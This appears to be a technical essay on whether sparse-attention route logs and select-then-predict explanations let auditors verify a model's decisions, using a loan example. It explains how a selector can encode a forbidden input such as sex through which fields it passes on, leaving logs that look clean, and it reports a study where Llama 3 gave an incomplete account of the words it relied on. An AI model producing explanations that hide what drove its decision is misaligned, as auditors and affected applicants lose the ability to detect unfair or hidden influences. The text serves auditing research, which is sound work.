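$$y_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\exp(e_{ij})\,v_j}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(e_{il})}$$

The gate $A_{ij}$ appears above the line but not below it.

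Suppose a head attends to the income and the sex marker, and the gate to the sex marker is closed. If both scores are 0, the income gets a weight of $1/(1+1)=0.5$. If changing the sex marker raises its score to $\ln 3$, the income's weight falls to $1/(1+3)=0.25$. The log is identical because the gate is closed in both cases, but the head passes on half as much of the income in the second case.

A change in the closed position's score multiplies all the open weights by the same factor, which makes the head's output stronger or weaker without changing the mix of values in it. In each head, a closed input can therefore affect each position that could otherwise read it, but only through one number, which is more than enough to distinguish two sexes.

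The leak will usually be smaller than in this example, because Draye and colleagues compute the gate and the score from the same query and key. With keys of length 64, a score of $\ln 3$ corresponds to a gate that closes only about once in 6,600 draws. Connections that close reliably have low scores and so add less to the total. The earlier case, where a different first name moved the income's weight from 0.876 to 0.844, is more typical. A shift of that size could still reverse a borderline decision, and noninterference allows no shift.

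The theorem by Xu and colleagues helps to locate the problem. In ordinary attention, an earlier position can affect a head's output through its value and through its key. They show that the effect of a small change by either route is proportional to the attention weight, so a weight of zero blocks both. In the gated formula, the effect of a small change in the key is instead

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial k_j}=\alpha_{ij}\,\big(A_{ij}v_j-y_i\big)\,\frac{q_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

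with the gates held fixed. When the gate closes, $A_{ij}$ is zero and the value drops out, but $-\alpha_{ij}\,y_i\,q_i^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$ remains. The softmax weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is never zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these gates if an auditor treats "closed" as meaning "not read".

Software does not always follow a published formula exactly, but Draye and colleagues don't mention any step in their program that removes closed positions from the denominator. Their appendix states that the sparse version differs from standard attention only in computing the gates as it runs and multiplying them in. An auditor would have to confirm this in the code that made the decision.

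Applying the mask before the softmax removes the leak:

$$y_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\exp(e_{ij})\,v_j}{\sum_{l\le i}A_{il}\exp(e_{il})}$$

A closed position now drops out of both sums. In the example, the income gets a weight of 1 whatever the sex marker's score. Horsch and colleagues use this version and attribute it to Lei and colleagues. But Lei and colleagues' printed formula has the gate only in the numerator, which is another reason to check code rather than papers.

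Developers would have to train the model with the new formula, because moving the mask in a finished model would raise the income's weight from 0.5 to 1, and the later layers were trained on the old amounts. They would also need a rule for heads in which every connection is closed, since the formula then divides zero by zero. They could set the output to zero, and in a model as sparse as Draye and colleagues' GPT-2 this rule would apply most of the time. Masking before the softmax would fix only this leak, because the gates would still depend on the content of the positions they close off.

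### How far a sparse model can reach

Closing more than 99% of the connections may seem bound to leave many inputs without a path to the answer. The figures for OLMo-7B suggest otherwise. Draye and colleagues kept 0.44% of its connections open on texts of 512 tokens, and each layer has 32 heads. Assume that the percentage refers to the connections a backward-looking model can have, including each position's connection to itself. That is $512\times 513/2=131{,}328$ per head. About 578 of them stay open, or 1.13 per position, and over 32 heads each position has

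$$0.0044\times\frac{513}{2}\times 32\approx 36$$

open connections per layer on average. If the percentage instead refers to the full square of $512\times 512$ pairs, half of which can never open, the figure is about 72. Several heads often read the same position, so either figure is an upper limit on how many different positions an average position reads in one layer.

The number of tokens that can influence a position grows quickly from layer to layer. If a position reads 36 others, and each of those reads 36 others in the layer before, there are $36\times 36=1{,}296$ two-step paths, more than twice the number of tokens in the text. Many of these paths will start from the same few tokens, so this doesn't prove that every token reaches the answer. But two layers could be enough for every token to reach it, and OLMo-7B has 32 layers.

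A far sparser model than the one Draye and colleagues describe can still connect every token to the last position. Each position could read at most one other per layer: the one just before it in layer 1, the one two places back in layer 2, the one four places back in layer 3, and so on, doubling each time. After nine layers, the last of 512 positions would have a path from every token. This takes about 4,100 open connections. In a model with as many heads and layers as OLMo-7B, that is 0.003% of the total, less than a hundredth of what Draye and colleagues left open.

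Their training penalty counts open connections, regardless of where the paths lead. Lei and colleagues instead penalise the number of paths, and Horsch and colleagues train towards a set share of all possible paths, usually 5%. Both methods still count a path from income the same as a path from the sex marker. If the sex marker helps the model predict the past lending decisions it learns from, training will tend to keep a path from the marker open.

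### Open paths without influence

An open path, like a single open connection, shows only that the model had access to the input. A head may read the sex marker and copy nothing from it that later layers use. Two paths may also cancel out, if one head raises the score for "approve" when the marker is "F" and another lowers it by the same amount. The number of paths in the path matrix is also a poor measure of strength, because five paths together can have less effect than a single path.

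Xu and colleagues studied how often models read text without using it. They collected prompts from open-source programs that fill gaps in a template with a user's question, a retrieved document or other text. They counted a piece of text as used if the output visibly reflected its content or a decision based on it. The models did not use between 12% and 14% of the pieces, because they ignored the text, couldn't use it or refused the request. In one example, the model read a delimiter, which only separates other pieces of text, but the output depended entirely on the user's query.

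Discarding the weaker connections doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can attend heavily to an input without using it, and that an input that gets little attention can still decide the output. They therefore trained a tool on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention, across all the heads, indicate that an input was used. When set to miss about 1% of the used inputs, the tool correctly ruled out 43.9% to 65.6% of the unused ones, depending on the model. The attention patterns for the rest were too similar to those for used inputs. The 1% is an average over programs similar to those in the calibration data, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular applicant's file.

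Lei and colleagues nevertheless treat an open path as a cause, and in their setting this works fairly well. In two simulated environments where they knew which objects affected which, their model's path matrix differed from the true set of links by 1.51 and 1.17 links on average. An ordinary transformer, with the best cut-off on its attention weights, differed by 6.37 and 6.29. These figures measure how well the paths match the physics of the simulation, but a lender's auditor needs to know whether the model's output would change if one input changed. A model can have a path that matches a real link and still make little use of it.

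## When the choice of inputs carries the decision

The gates and indexers described so far use the text itself to choose what to read, so the choice can depend on inputs missing from the log. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in select-then-predict models. In these models, a selector network reads the whole input and picks out a few pieces, and a predictor network makes the decision from those pieces alone. The list of selected pieces serves as the explanation and is about the simplest possible route log.

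### Select-then-predict models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, applied this design to beer reviews. Their selector keeps or drops each word of a review, and their predictor estimates a rating, for example of the beer's appearance, from the words that remain. Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The two networks train together to minimise

$$\lVert \hat y-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

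where $y$ is the reviewer's rating, $\hat y$ is the predictor's estimate, and $z_t$ is one if the selector keeps word $t$ and zero if it doesn't. The first term penalises wrong ratings and the second penalises long selections. The third favours whole phrases over scattered words. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance.

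Training two networks together is unstable, so results can vary widely between runs. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, a method that separates the steps. First, an ordinary classifier processes the full texts, and each word gets an importance score, for example from the classifier's attention weights. FRESH then keeps the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of each text and trains a new classifier on only those words. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect, against 0.95 for a model given the full texts. The gap was larger on single sentences (0.81 against 0.90).

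Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected words. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this advantage "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected inputs contribute nothing to the prediction. A lender would want this guarantee for an applicant's first name, but it covers only the predictor. The selector has access to the whole file, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily explain why it selected one passage over another.

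### One pixel is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how much information the choice of inputs can carry without violating the certificate. They trained L2X, an existing select-then-predict method, to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, and allowed the selector to pass on only one pixel. The predictor still named the right digit 96% of the time.

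A single pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well. The information came from the pixel's position. The selector had itself learned to recognise the digit and to pick a pixel from a different place for each one. The predictor had learned this code. This is encoding, in which the choice of inputs, and not only their content, conveys the answer to the predictor. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a predictor that had never learned the code, its accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing.

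Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey

$$\log_2 784\approx 9.6\ \text{bits},$$

while naming one of ten digits takes only $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. A loan decision takes one bit, so a selector that passes on either the income or the debts already has a large enough code for "approve" and "deny". Sparse attention offers far more room. When DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer picks 2,048 of 128,000 positions, the choice could in principle carry about 15,000 bits. How much such choices carry in practice is a separate matter, but Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SPARLEAK*, inferred attributes of users' queries and much of the models' replies from the memory traces of sparse attention.

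The first of two lemmas by Jethani and colleagues states that joint training rewards encoding. It assumes that the inputs fully determine the correct label, that there are at least as many inputs as possible labels, and that each additional selected input adds a penalty. Under these assumptions, the best-scoring pair of networks never selects more than one input. The proof assigns a different input to each label. The selector works out the label and passes on the input assigned to it, and the predictor looks up which label that input stands for. The predictions are perfect, and selecting more inputs would only add to the penalty. A more general version covers uncertain labels, with each selection standing for a different set of probabilities.

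A selector can also send a signal by passing on nothing. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives the example of adding two numbers that are each zero or one. The selector passes on the first number if both are one, the second if exactly one is, and neither if both are zero. The predictor always gets the sum right, although it never receives both numbers.

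The lemma describes the best possible score, which real training may not reach, but codes of this kind do appear in models trained on text. In one example that Liu and colleagues chose as an illustration, the selector picked only a full stop to explain a positive review of a beer's appearance. They also trained a selector to keep 10% of each review with no incentive to keep useful words. A predictor learned to classify these excerpts with about 95% accuracy, whereas a predictor trained on full reviews reached only 58% on the same excerpts. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so the experiment shows how readily a predictor learns accidental patterns but is weaker evidence of how well a code would work in use.

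FRESH trains its selector separately and doesn't reward it for helping the predictor, so the lemma doesn't apply. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested FRESH anyway, along with two jointly trained methods. They used a new network to predict the model's decision from only the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without any words. For FRESH, the predictions beat chance on all six datasets, though often narrowly (54% against 50% for film reviews, 35% against 25% for news topics). For the method of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, they reached 69% and 41% on the same two datasets. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, the predictors could have used the pattern, but these results don't prove that they did.

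### Inputs that decide which inputs matter

The second lemma concerns inputs that determine which other inputs are relevant. Jethani and colleagues call them control-flow features, and their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin is abnormal, an image of the heart is the most informative next input. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin matters for every patient, but a jointly trained selector can leave it out by passing on the heart image when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal.

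Suppose the correct answer follows a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of relevant inputs. By the lemma, the best-scoring selector leaves out any input that serves only to choose the branch. The proof compares a selector that passes on every input along the branch with one that passes on only the inputs at its end. Both allow equally good predictions, because the set at the end is enough to identify the branch. The second selector incurs a smaller penalty because it selects fewer inputs.

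In tests on artificial data with one control-flow input, the jointly trained methods selected that input, which a complete explanation should always include, 24% to 62% of the time. According to the lemma, they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections partly to incomplete training and partly to settings that let the selector include an extra input without penalty.

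In the loan file, the applicant's sex could play the part of troponin. Take a selector that reads the sex marker and passes on income for men and debts for women. The predictor approves anyone with an income of \$60,000 and denies anyone with debts of \$30,000. Two applicants with the same finances then get opposite answers:

| Applicant | Income | Debts | Passed to the predictor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
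| Man | \$60,000 | \$30,000 | income | approve |
| Woman | \$60,000 | \$30,000 | debts | deny |

The predictor never receives the sex marker. Each log lists one permitted field, and each decision looks reasonable given that field, so an auditor who examined either log alone would find nothing wrong. With many logs and a record of each applicant's sex, the auditor would see at once that the choice of field depends on sex, but a real selector could spread the same dependence over thousands of tokens.

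The outcome depends on sex even if the predictor hasn't learned the code and uses only the values of the income or debts, because the selector passes on favourable evidence about men and unfavourable evidence about women. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. In their example, a film review mentions the history of Iran and says the writer was disappointed that the film was so short. A selector could base its judgement on the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which any predictor would classify as negative. A reader would find this explanation convincing and wouldn't learn that the selector had relied on "Iran".

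### Implicit flows

Programmers would recognise the selector in the loan example as a conditional statement:

`if sex = "M" then z := income else z := debts`

Anyone who sees which field `z` holds can tell the applicant's sex, even though this line never copies the sex marker into `z`. Dorothy and Peter Denning called this an implicit flow in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977). In an explicit flow, the program copies a value or computes with it directly. A route log that records what moved from one place to another captures explicit flows but misses implicit ones.

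The Dennings proposed checking programs before they run. Their method treats every variable that either branch of a conditional can change as carrying information about the condition. If `z` must contain no information about sex, the check rejects the line above. It has to examine both branches because the skipped branch, which a log of the run would not contain, is part of what makes the result informative.

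The check is conservative: it would also reject a line that assigned the income to `z` in both branches, although `z` would then reveal nothing about sex. This is a serious problem for a neural selector, in which every input can affect every choice to some degree. The Dennings' rule would mark each selected item as depending on everything the selector had read, leaving the auditor with the same all-open record as an ordinary model.

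### Measuring encoding

A statistical test can be less strict, because it measures how much the choice reveals in practice. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) compares a prediction from the values of the selected inputs with a prediction from those values and the fact that the selector chose them. If the predictions differ, the selection encodes.

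Let $v$ be a set of inputs, $a$ their values in a particular file, and $E_v$ a marker that equals one when the selector chooses exactly that set. A selection rule encodes if, for some share of cases greater than zero,

$$y\not\perp E_v \mid x_v=a$$

When the choice of inputs carries the decision, the label $y$ still depends on whether the selector chose $v$, even once the values of $v$ are known. That is, $P(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)$ differs from $P(y\mid x_v=a)$.

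Suppose equal numbers of men and women earn \$60,000, and half of these women have debts high enough to be denied a loan. The selector from the table passes on income for all the men, who are all approved, and debts for all the women, half of whom are denied. Among everyone with that income, 75% get a loan. Among those whose log lists the income, 100% do. The gap comes from the sex marker, which is not recorded in the log.

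Researchers can take $y$ to be either the true outcome in the data or the model's own decision, and Puli and colleagues note that the literature often blurs the two. An auditor needs the model's decision, and the absence of encoding would then be a strong result. If the predictor always gives the same answer for the same selection, everyone whose log lists only an income of \$60,000 gets the same decision. If the selection also doesn't encode, the fact that the log lists income adds no information about the decision beyond the income itself, so everyone else with that income must get the same decision too, whatever their sex or first name. This amounts to noninterference for every combination of inputs that occurs among the applicants.

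To detect encoding, Puli and colleagues combine two quantities into a score called STRIPE-X:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x_v=a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

The first term, which Jethani and colleagues introduced as EVAL-X, measures how well the selected values predict the label on their own. The second term is a penalty based on the mutual information $I$, which measures how much the selector's choice adds to what the values already reveal about the label. The average of $I$ is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode. The researchers set the weight $\alpha$ to 20. They estimate both terms with trained networks. One predicts the label from random subsets of the input, and the other predicts which set the selector chose, with and without the label as input.

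The penalty is necessary because EVAL-X can rank an encoding selection above a non-encoding one. In one test, each picture had four patches, and the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. A selection that showed only the relevant photograph, but hid the colour that made it relevant, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X. Always showing the same photograph, which can't encode anything, scored −0.61. On STRIPE-X, the first selection scored −0.87 and the second still scored −0.61. Guessing from the overall frequency of the two labels would score −0.69, and with accurate estimates, only an encoding selection can score below that.

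Puli and colleagues also found encoding in a language model's account of its reasons. They gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective was correct. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

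With enough of a lender's logs, an auditor could run the same test, but the result would describe the lender's selection rule across many applicants and could not clear any individual decision. The result would also depend on how well the auditor's own networks estimate the probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can make scores too high or too low.

### Keeping the predictor from learning the code

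Jethani and colleagues proposed training the predictor on random selections. Each input has a 50% chance of reaching the predictor, whatever the file contains, so the pattern of selected inputs carries no information for the predictor to learn. The selector then trains against this predictor, and they call the resulting model REAL-X. On handwritten digits it was 93.8% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that read every pixel, and its selections followed the strokes of the digits. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08.

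Accuracy is lost, and the predictor also has to handle any subset of the inputs, the number of which doubles with each input added. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant inputs than some of the jointly trained methods. On one artificial dataset, 10.7% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

A larger problem is that random training constrains only the predictor. In the loan example, a predictor trained this way would still approve an income of \$60,000 and deny debts of \$30,000, and the selector could still use sex to choose which one to show. Puli and colleagues found this in practice when they limited REAL-X to one patch in the animal pictures. It showed the relevant photograph and hid the colour in every case. REAL-X had always included the control-flow input in the tests by Jethani and colleagues, where it could select as many inputs as it needed, so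 a tight limit on explanation length seems to bring the problem back.

Oosterhuis and colleagues used another test to show that REAL-X's choice of inputs carries information. They built a task with ten binary inputs and calculated the highest accuracy possible for a given number of selected inputs if the choice itself carried no information. REAL-X and three other methods exceeded this limit.

Two more recent remedies also work on the predictor. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) fills unselected inputs with values drawn at random from the data instead of leaving them blank, so that the predictor can't easily detect which inputs are missing. Both networks can then train together without developing the usual code. Liu and colleagues add a third network that searches each text for pieces that push the predictor towards the wrong label, and train the predictor to favour no label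 when given those pieces. This is meant to catch meaningless signals such as the full stop. But income and debts are both genuine evidence about a borrower, so neither remedy would prevent a selector from choosing between them by sex. If random filling continues after training, a lender may also get different decisions from two runs on the same file.

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which contradicts Oosterhuis and colleagues, but mostly because the two groups define leakage differently. Ellinson and colleagues are concerned with predictors that exploit the pattern of missing inputs, while Oosterhuis and colleagues count any selection that depends on values it leaves out. An auditor needs the second, stricter standard because the selector in the loan example would pass the first.

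### Restricting the selector

The lender could instead keep forbidden inputs away from the selector. If neither network receives the sex marker, no choice can depend on it in any file, and the lender needs no statistical test to show this. The selector could still infer sex from a proxy such as a job title. It could also base its choice on one permitted input and pass on another. For instance, it could use the postcode to decide to show the predictor only the debts, and the log would still be an inaccurate record of the reasons for the decision.

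This remedy doesn't work for text that the model has to read. The lender can't withhold the bank letter from the selector if the letter may contain relevant evidence. The hidden sentence in the letter could then lead the selector to pass on only the favourable parts of the file, and the sentence itself would never appear in the log.

Fixing the selection in advance removes encoding. If the predictor receives income, debts and payment history for every applicant, the choice is constant and so carries no information about any of them. But accuracy is lower where different cases need different evidence. In the animal pictures, the fixed choice scored −0.61, against −0.34 for the best selection that adapted to each picture. A lender with three permitted fields may lose very little accuracy, since it can show the predictor all three every time. It would lose more with letters and bank statements,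 where the relevant passage may be anywhere.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection adapted to each case leaks nothing if and only if the probability of choosing a set of inputs depends solely on the values in that set. Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by revealing inputs one step at a time. The first choice is the same for everyone. Each later choice depends only on values already revealed, and the selector can't take back anything it has revealed. In the loan file, the selector might always start with income, then reveal debts if the income is low and payment history if it is high. It could choose by sex only after revealing the sex marker, which would then appear in the log. The method guarantees that the log lists every input that affected the choice, but it doesn't stop a model from using a forbidden input.

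In tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues on three artificial datasets with a control-flow input, SUWR always selected that input and predicted more accurately than REAL-X and the jointly trained methods. However, the selector must make its first choice without seeing any input values, and if it may reveal only one input, that input must be the same for everyone wherever all combinations of values can occur. Each step also requires another run of the selector. The largest inputs in these experiments were 784-pixel images, and a 2,000-token loan file would need either many steps or large blocks of text at each step.

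The learned gates in Draye and colleagues' models do not meet this condition, because each gate depends on the content it may exclude. To meet it, a transformer would have to open or close each connection before computing anything from the content at the other end.

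## The dispute over whether attention explains a decision

A route log shows what a model read, which an auditor might take as the reason for its decision. In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights justify that inference. Their experiments are dated because the models were very small by today's standards and were mostly recurrent networks, which transformers have largely replaced. The arguments are less dated, and later researchers have tested some of them on sparse attention.

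A recurrent network reads a text word by word. Most of the networks in the dispute read it in both directions and produced a vector for each word, called its hidden state, which could hold information from the whole text. An attention layer then computed a weighted sum of the hidden states, and a classifier made its prediction from that sum. Researchers often coloured the words by attention weight and presented the picture as an explanation of the prediction.

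### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights lead to different predictions. Both should be true if attention weights explain a prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two such measures: how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word, and how far it moves when the word is deleted. For film reviews, agreement in ranking was about 0.37 on the first measure and 0.30 on the second, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For messages about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1 on the first measure. In a simpler model, where each hidden state came from a single word, agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They therefore suspected that the recurrent network was mixing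 information from different words before the model applied attention.

For the second test, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. The prediction often barely moved, even where one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For one alternative $\tilde\alpha$ to the original weights $\alpha$, the search solves

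$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\mathrm{JSD}$, measures how different two sets of weights are, from 0 to about 0.69. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TVD}$, measures how far the predicted probabilities $\hat y$ have moved, and its limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the search found weights with a $\mathrm{JSD}$ close to the maximum.

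In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that focused on "was" and gave the same prediction. They argued that the two sets of weights can't both be right about which word was responsible. A lender could similarly have two sets of weights for the same denial, one highlighting the applicant's debts and the other the postcode.

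There were exceptions. When a model correctly recognised diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, moving its attention to other words tended to change the prediction, probably because the prediction depended on just a few words.

### Removing what got the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights identified the most important hidden states, ignoring how those states related to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classifier again.

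Their main models attended to words within each sentence and then to the sentences of a document. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removing the top-weighted sentence nor removing a random one instead changed the decision. This was surprising, since most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy explains part of it, as with the applicant's debts and payment history. If several sentences in a question are about sport, a model can classify it correctly without any one of them, so this result doesn't prove that the top sentence was irrelevant.

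Serrano and Smith therefore also removed hidden states one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. They compared this order with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information across words, the gradient order changed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The attention order still did better than a random one.

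The result again depended on how much the model mixed information between words. In recurrent models, the decision often didn't change until most of the hidden states had been removed. It changed sooner in models that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and soonest in models with no mixing. In the models with no mixing, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients did.

### The reply

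Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without using those parameters, and did not show that any trained model would produce them.

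The search also had a great deal of freedom. A classifier with two classes reduces the weighted hidden states $h_i$ to a single score,

$$s=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(\theta\cdot h_i)$$

where $\theta$ holds the classifier's own weights. Any attention weights that add up to one and give the same $s$ give the same prediction. An average film review in the data had 179 words, so 179 weights had to meet only two conditions. That leaves 177 independent ways to change them, and it would be strange if the search had found nothing.

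Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide a valid explanation of a model's decision even if other explanations exist.

They then proposed four tests, the first of which gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, the models did almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect), so those datasets could not settle whether attention explains a decision. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

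Next, they trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention hardly varied on single sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

The third test used the attention weights to guide a much simpler network that processed each word separately. If the weights capture something about the words themselves, they should help this network too.

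| Source of the weights | Score on diabetes | Score on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text it minimised

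$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. $\mathrm{KL}$ is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference.

Such adversaries exist. On film reviews, one scored 0.906, as good as the original, with an average divergence of 0.405 between the two sets of weights. As the weights moved further apart, imitation lost more accuracy than the earlier search had suggested, except on single sentences, where the loss was negligible. The adversary's weights also usually worked poorly as guides for the simple network, although on a task about types of anaemia they worked as well as the originals.

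Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something real about the words. But they also used adversarial training to show that two models can make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, which they thought should worry anyone who wants the one true account of a prediction.

### Exact zeros over mixed inputs

Jain and Wallace had suggested addressing the problem with attention that selects a few inputs and excludes the rest completely. Jain and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides of the exchange, later worked together on FRESH, the select-then-predict method described earlier, which selects words in this way. Other researchers kept the attention layer and replaced softmax with a function that can output exact zeros.

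One such function is sparsemax, which takes the scores $z$ and returns the closest set of valid weights:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{p}\lVert p-z\rVert^2$$

where the weights $p$ can't be negative and must add up to one. In the earlier example, where softmax gave the income, postcode and first name weights of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. It also avoids the leak through the softmax denominator, because changing the score of an excluded item has no effect as long as the item stays excluded.

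*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested sparsemax on recurrent networks and small two-layer transformers, applying it to hidden states in which an encoder had already mixed information from different words. Compared with softmax, sparsemax attention agreed more with the importance of the hidden states but less with the importance of the original words. In the recurrent network for film reviews, agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.98 for hidden states and fell from 0.36 to 0.31 for words. In the transformer, it rose from 0.76 to 0.92 for hidden states and fell from 0.67 to 0.44 for words.

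In the recurrent network for single sentences, however, the agreement with the words rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may push a model to spread information over more hidden states, but their evidence is mixed. Sparsemax slightly lowered the average in five of six comparisons on a scale from 0, where one word determines a hidden state, to 1, where all words count equally. They also cite Treviso and Martins (2020), in which sparse attention made explanations more useful.

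For a route log, the result is mainly a warning against reading only the last layer. A recurrent network mixes words in a way that an attention log doesn't record, but a transformer mixes them through attention, so a log of every layer can include the mixing. Draye and colleagues put gates in all the layers of their models. This answers the objection about mixing, but not the earlier objection that a model may not use an open path.

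### When random gates do almost as well

*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) compares trained gates with random ones to test whether training ensures that a gate opens for relevant inputs. The random gates also computed their settings from the text, but with arbitrary parameters that stayed fixed during training.

The main experiments used a transformer with 31 million parameters that read 512 tokens at a time. The measure of quality was perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

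| | Trained gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and model trained together | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Gates added to a finished, frozen model | 37.29 | 46.86 |

Without gates, the model reached 37.32. When the gates and the rest of the model trained together, learned gates closed only about 9% of the gap between random gates and the ungated model. Aquino-Michaels calls this routing absorption, meaning that the rest of the model adapts to whatever gates it has, so their quality matters less. The model had about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, which may be why it could compensate so well. When the model was frozen and couldn't adapt, trained and random gates produced very different results.

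A larger model behaved similarly. With all 28 layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 frozen, perplexity was 31.6 points lower with trained gates than with random ones. With eight layers unfrozen, the gap shrank to 6.9 points, almost entirely because the model with random gates improved.

Unlike the gates of Draye and colleagues, these gates multiply attention by a factor between zero and one and never close completely, so a log would list every connection as open. In the frozen model, nothing forced the gates towards zero, so part of their success may have come from learning to let everything through. A test in which each position could read only 64 others provides better evidence that useful routing can be learned. Gates trained to imitate a frozen model's attention recovered more than 94% of the gap between random and ideal selection.

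Aquino-Michaels also tried hard limits while training everything together, and trained and random gates gave nearly the same results (71.22 and 71.24). But the software passed no training signal through the hard limit, so the "trained" gates had not learned anything. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when gates close completely and still learn, as in the models of Draye and colleagues.

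Even so, the comparison shows that a route log can accurately record which inputs a position had access to without showing which inputs were relevant to the decision. Suppose a random gate lets the answer's position read the postcode but not the income, and the model learns to bring the income in through another position. The log would correctly show that the answer's position had access to the postcode, but it would mislead an auditor who assumed that the model had chosen the postcode because it mattered.

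Even a gate that masks inputs at random can prove that an input was excluded, as long as the mask is fixed in advance.

Draye and colleagues compared their trained gates only with the dense model, not with random gates, so they can't tell whether the small circuits they found result from well-chosen connections or would appear in any model with so few. The most useful control would be a model trained in the same way with the same number of open connections, placed at random. Their gates may be protected against absorption because they use the same queries and keys as attention itself, rather than a small separate network that the model can work around.

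Other evidence suggests that the gates remove at least some irrelevant connections. In its later layers, dense GPT-2 gives much of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. In the sparse version, this attention drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. The sparse model also needed 16.1 times fewer connections than the dense one to account for 90% of the influence between the traced internal features. These results support a link between open connections and relevance on average, but an individual connection recorded in a log could still be irrelevant.

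### Circuits that work but mislead

A similar dispute concerns the search that Gao and colleagues used to extract circuits from weight-sparse models. The search freezes every component outside the circuit at its average value, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, swaps internal values between inputs that are equivalent under the proposed explanation and checks whether the model still works.

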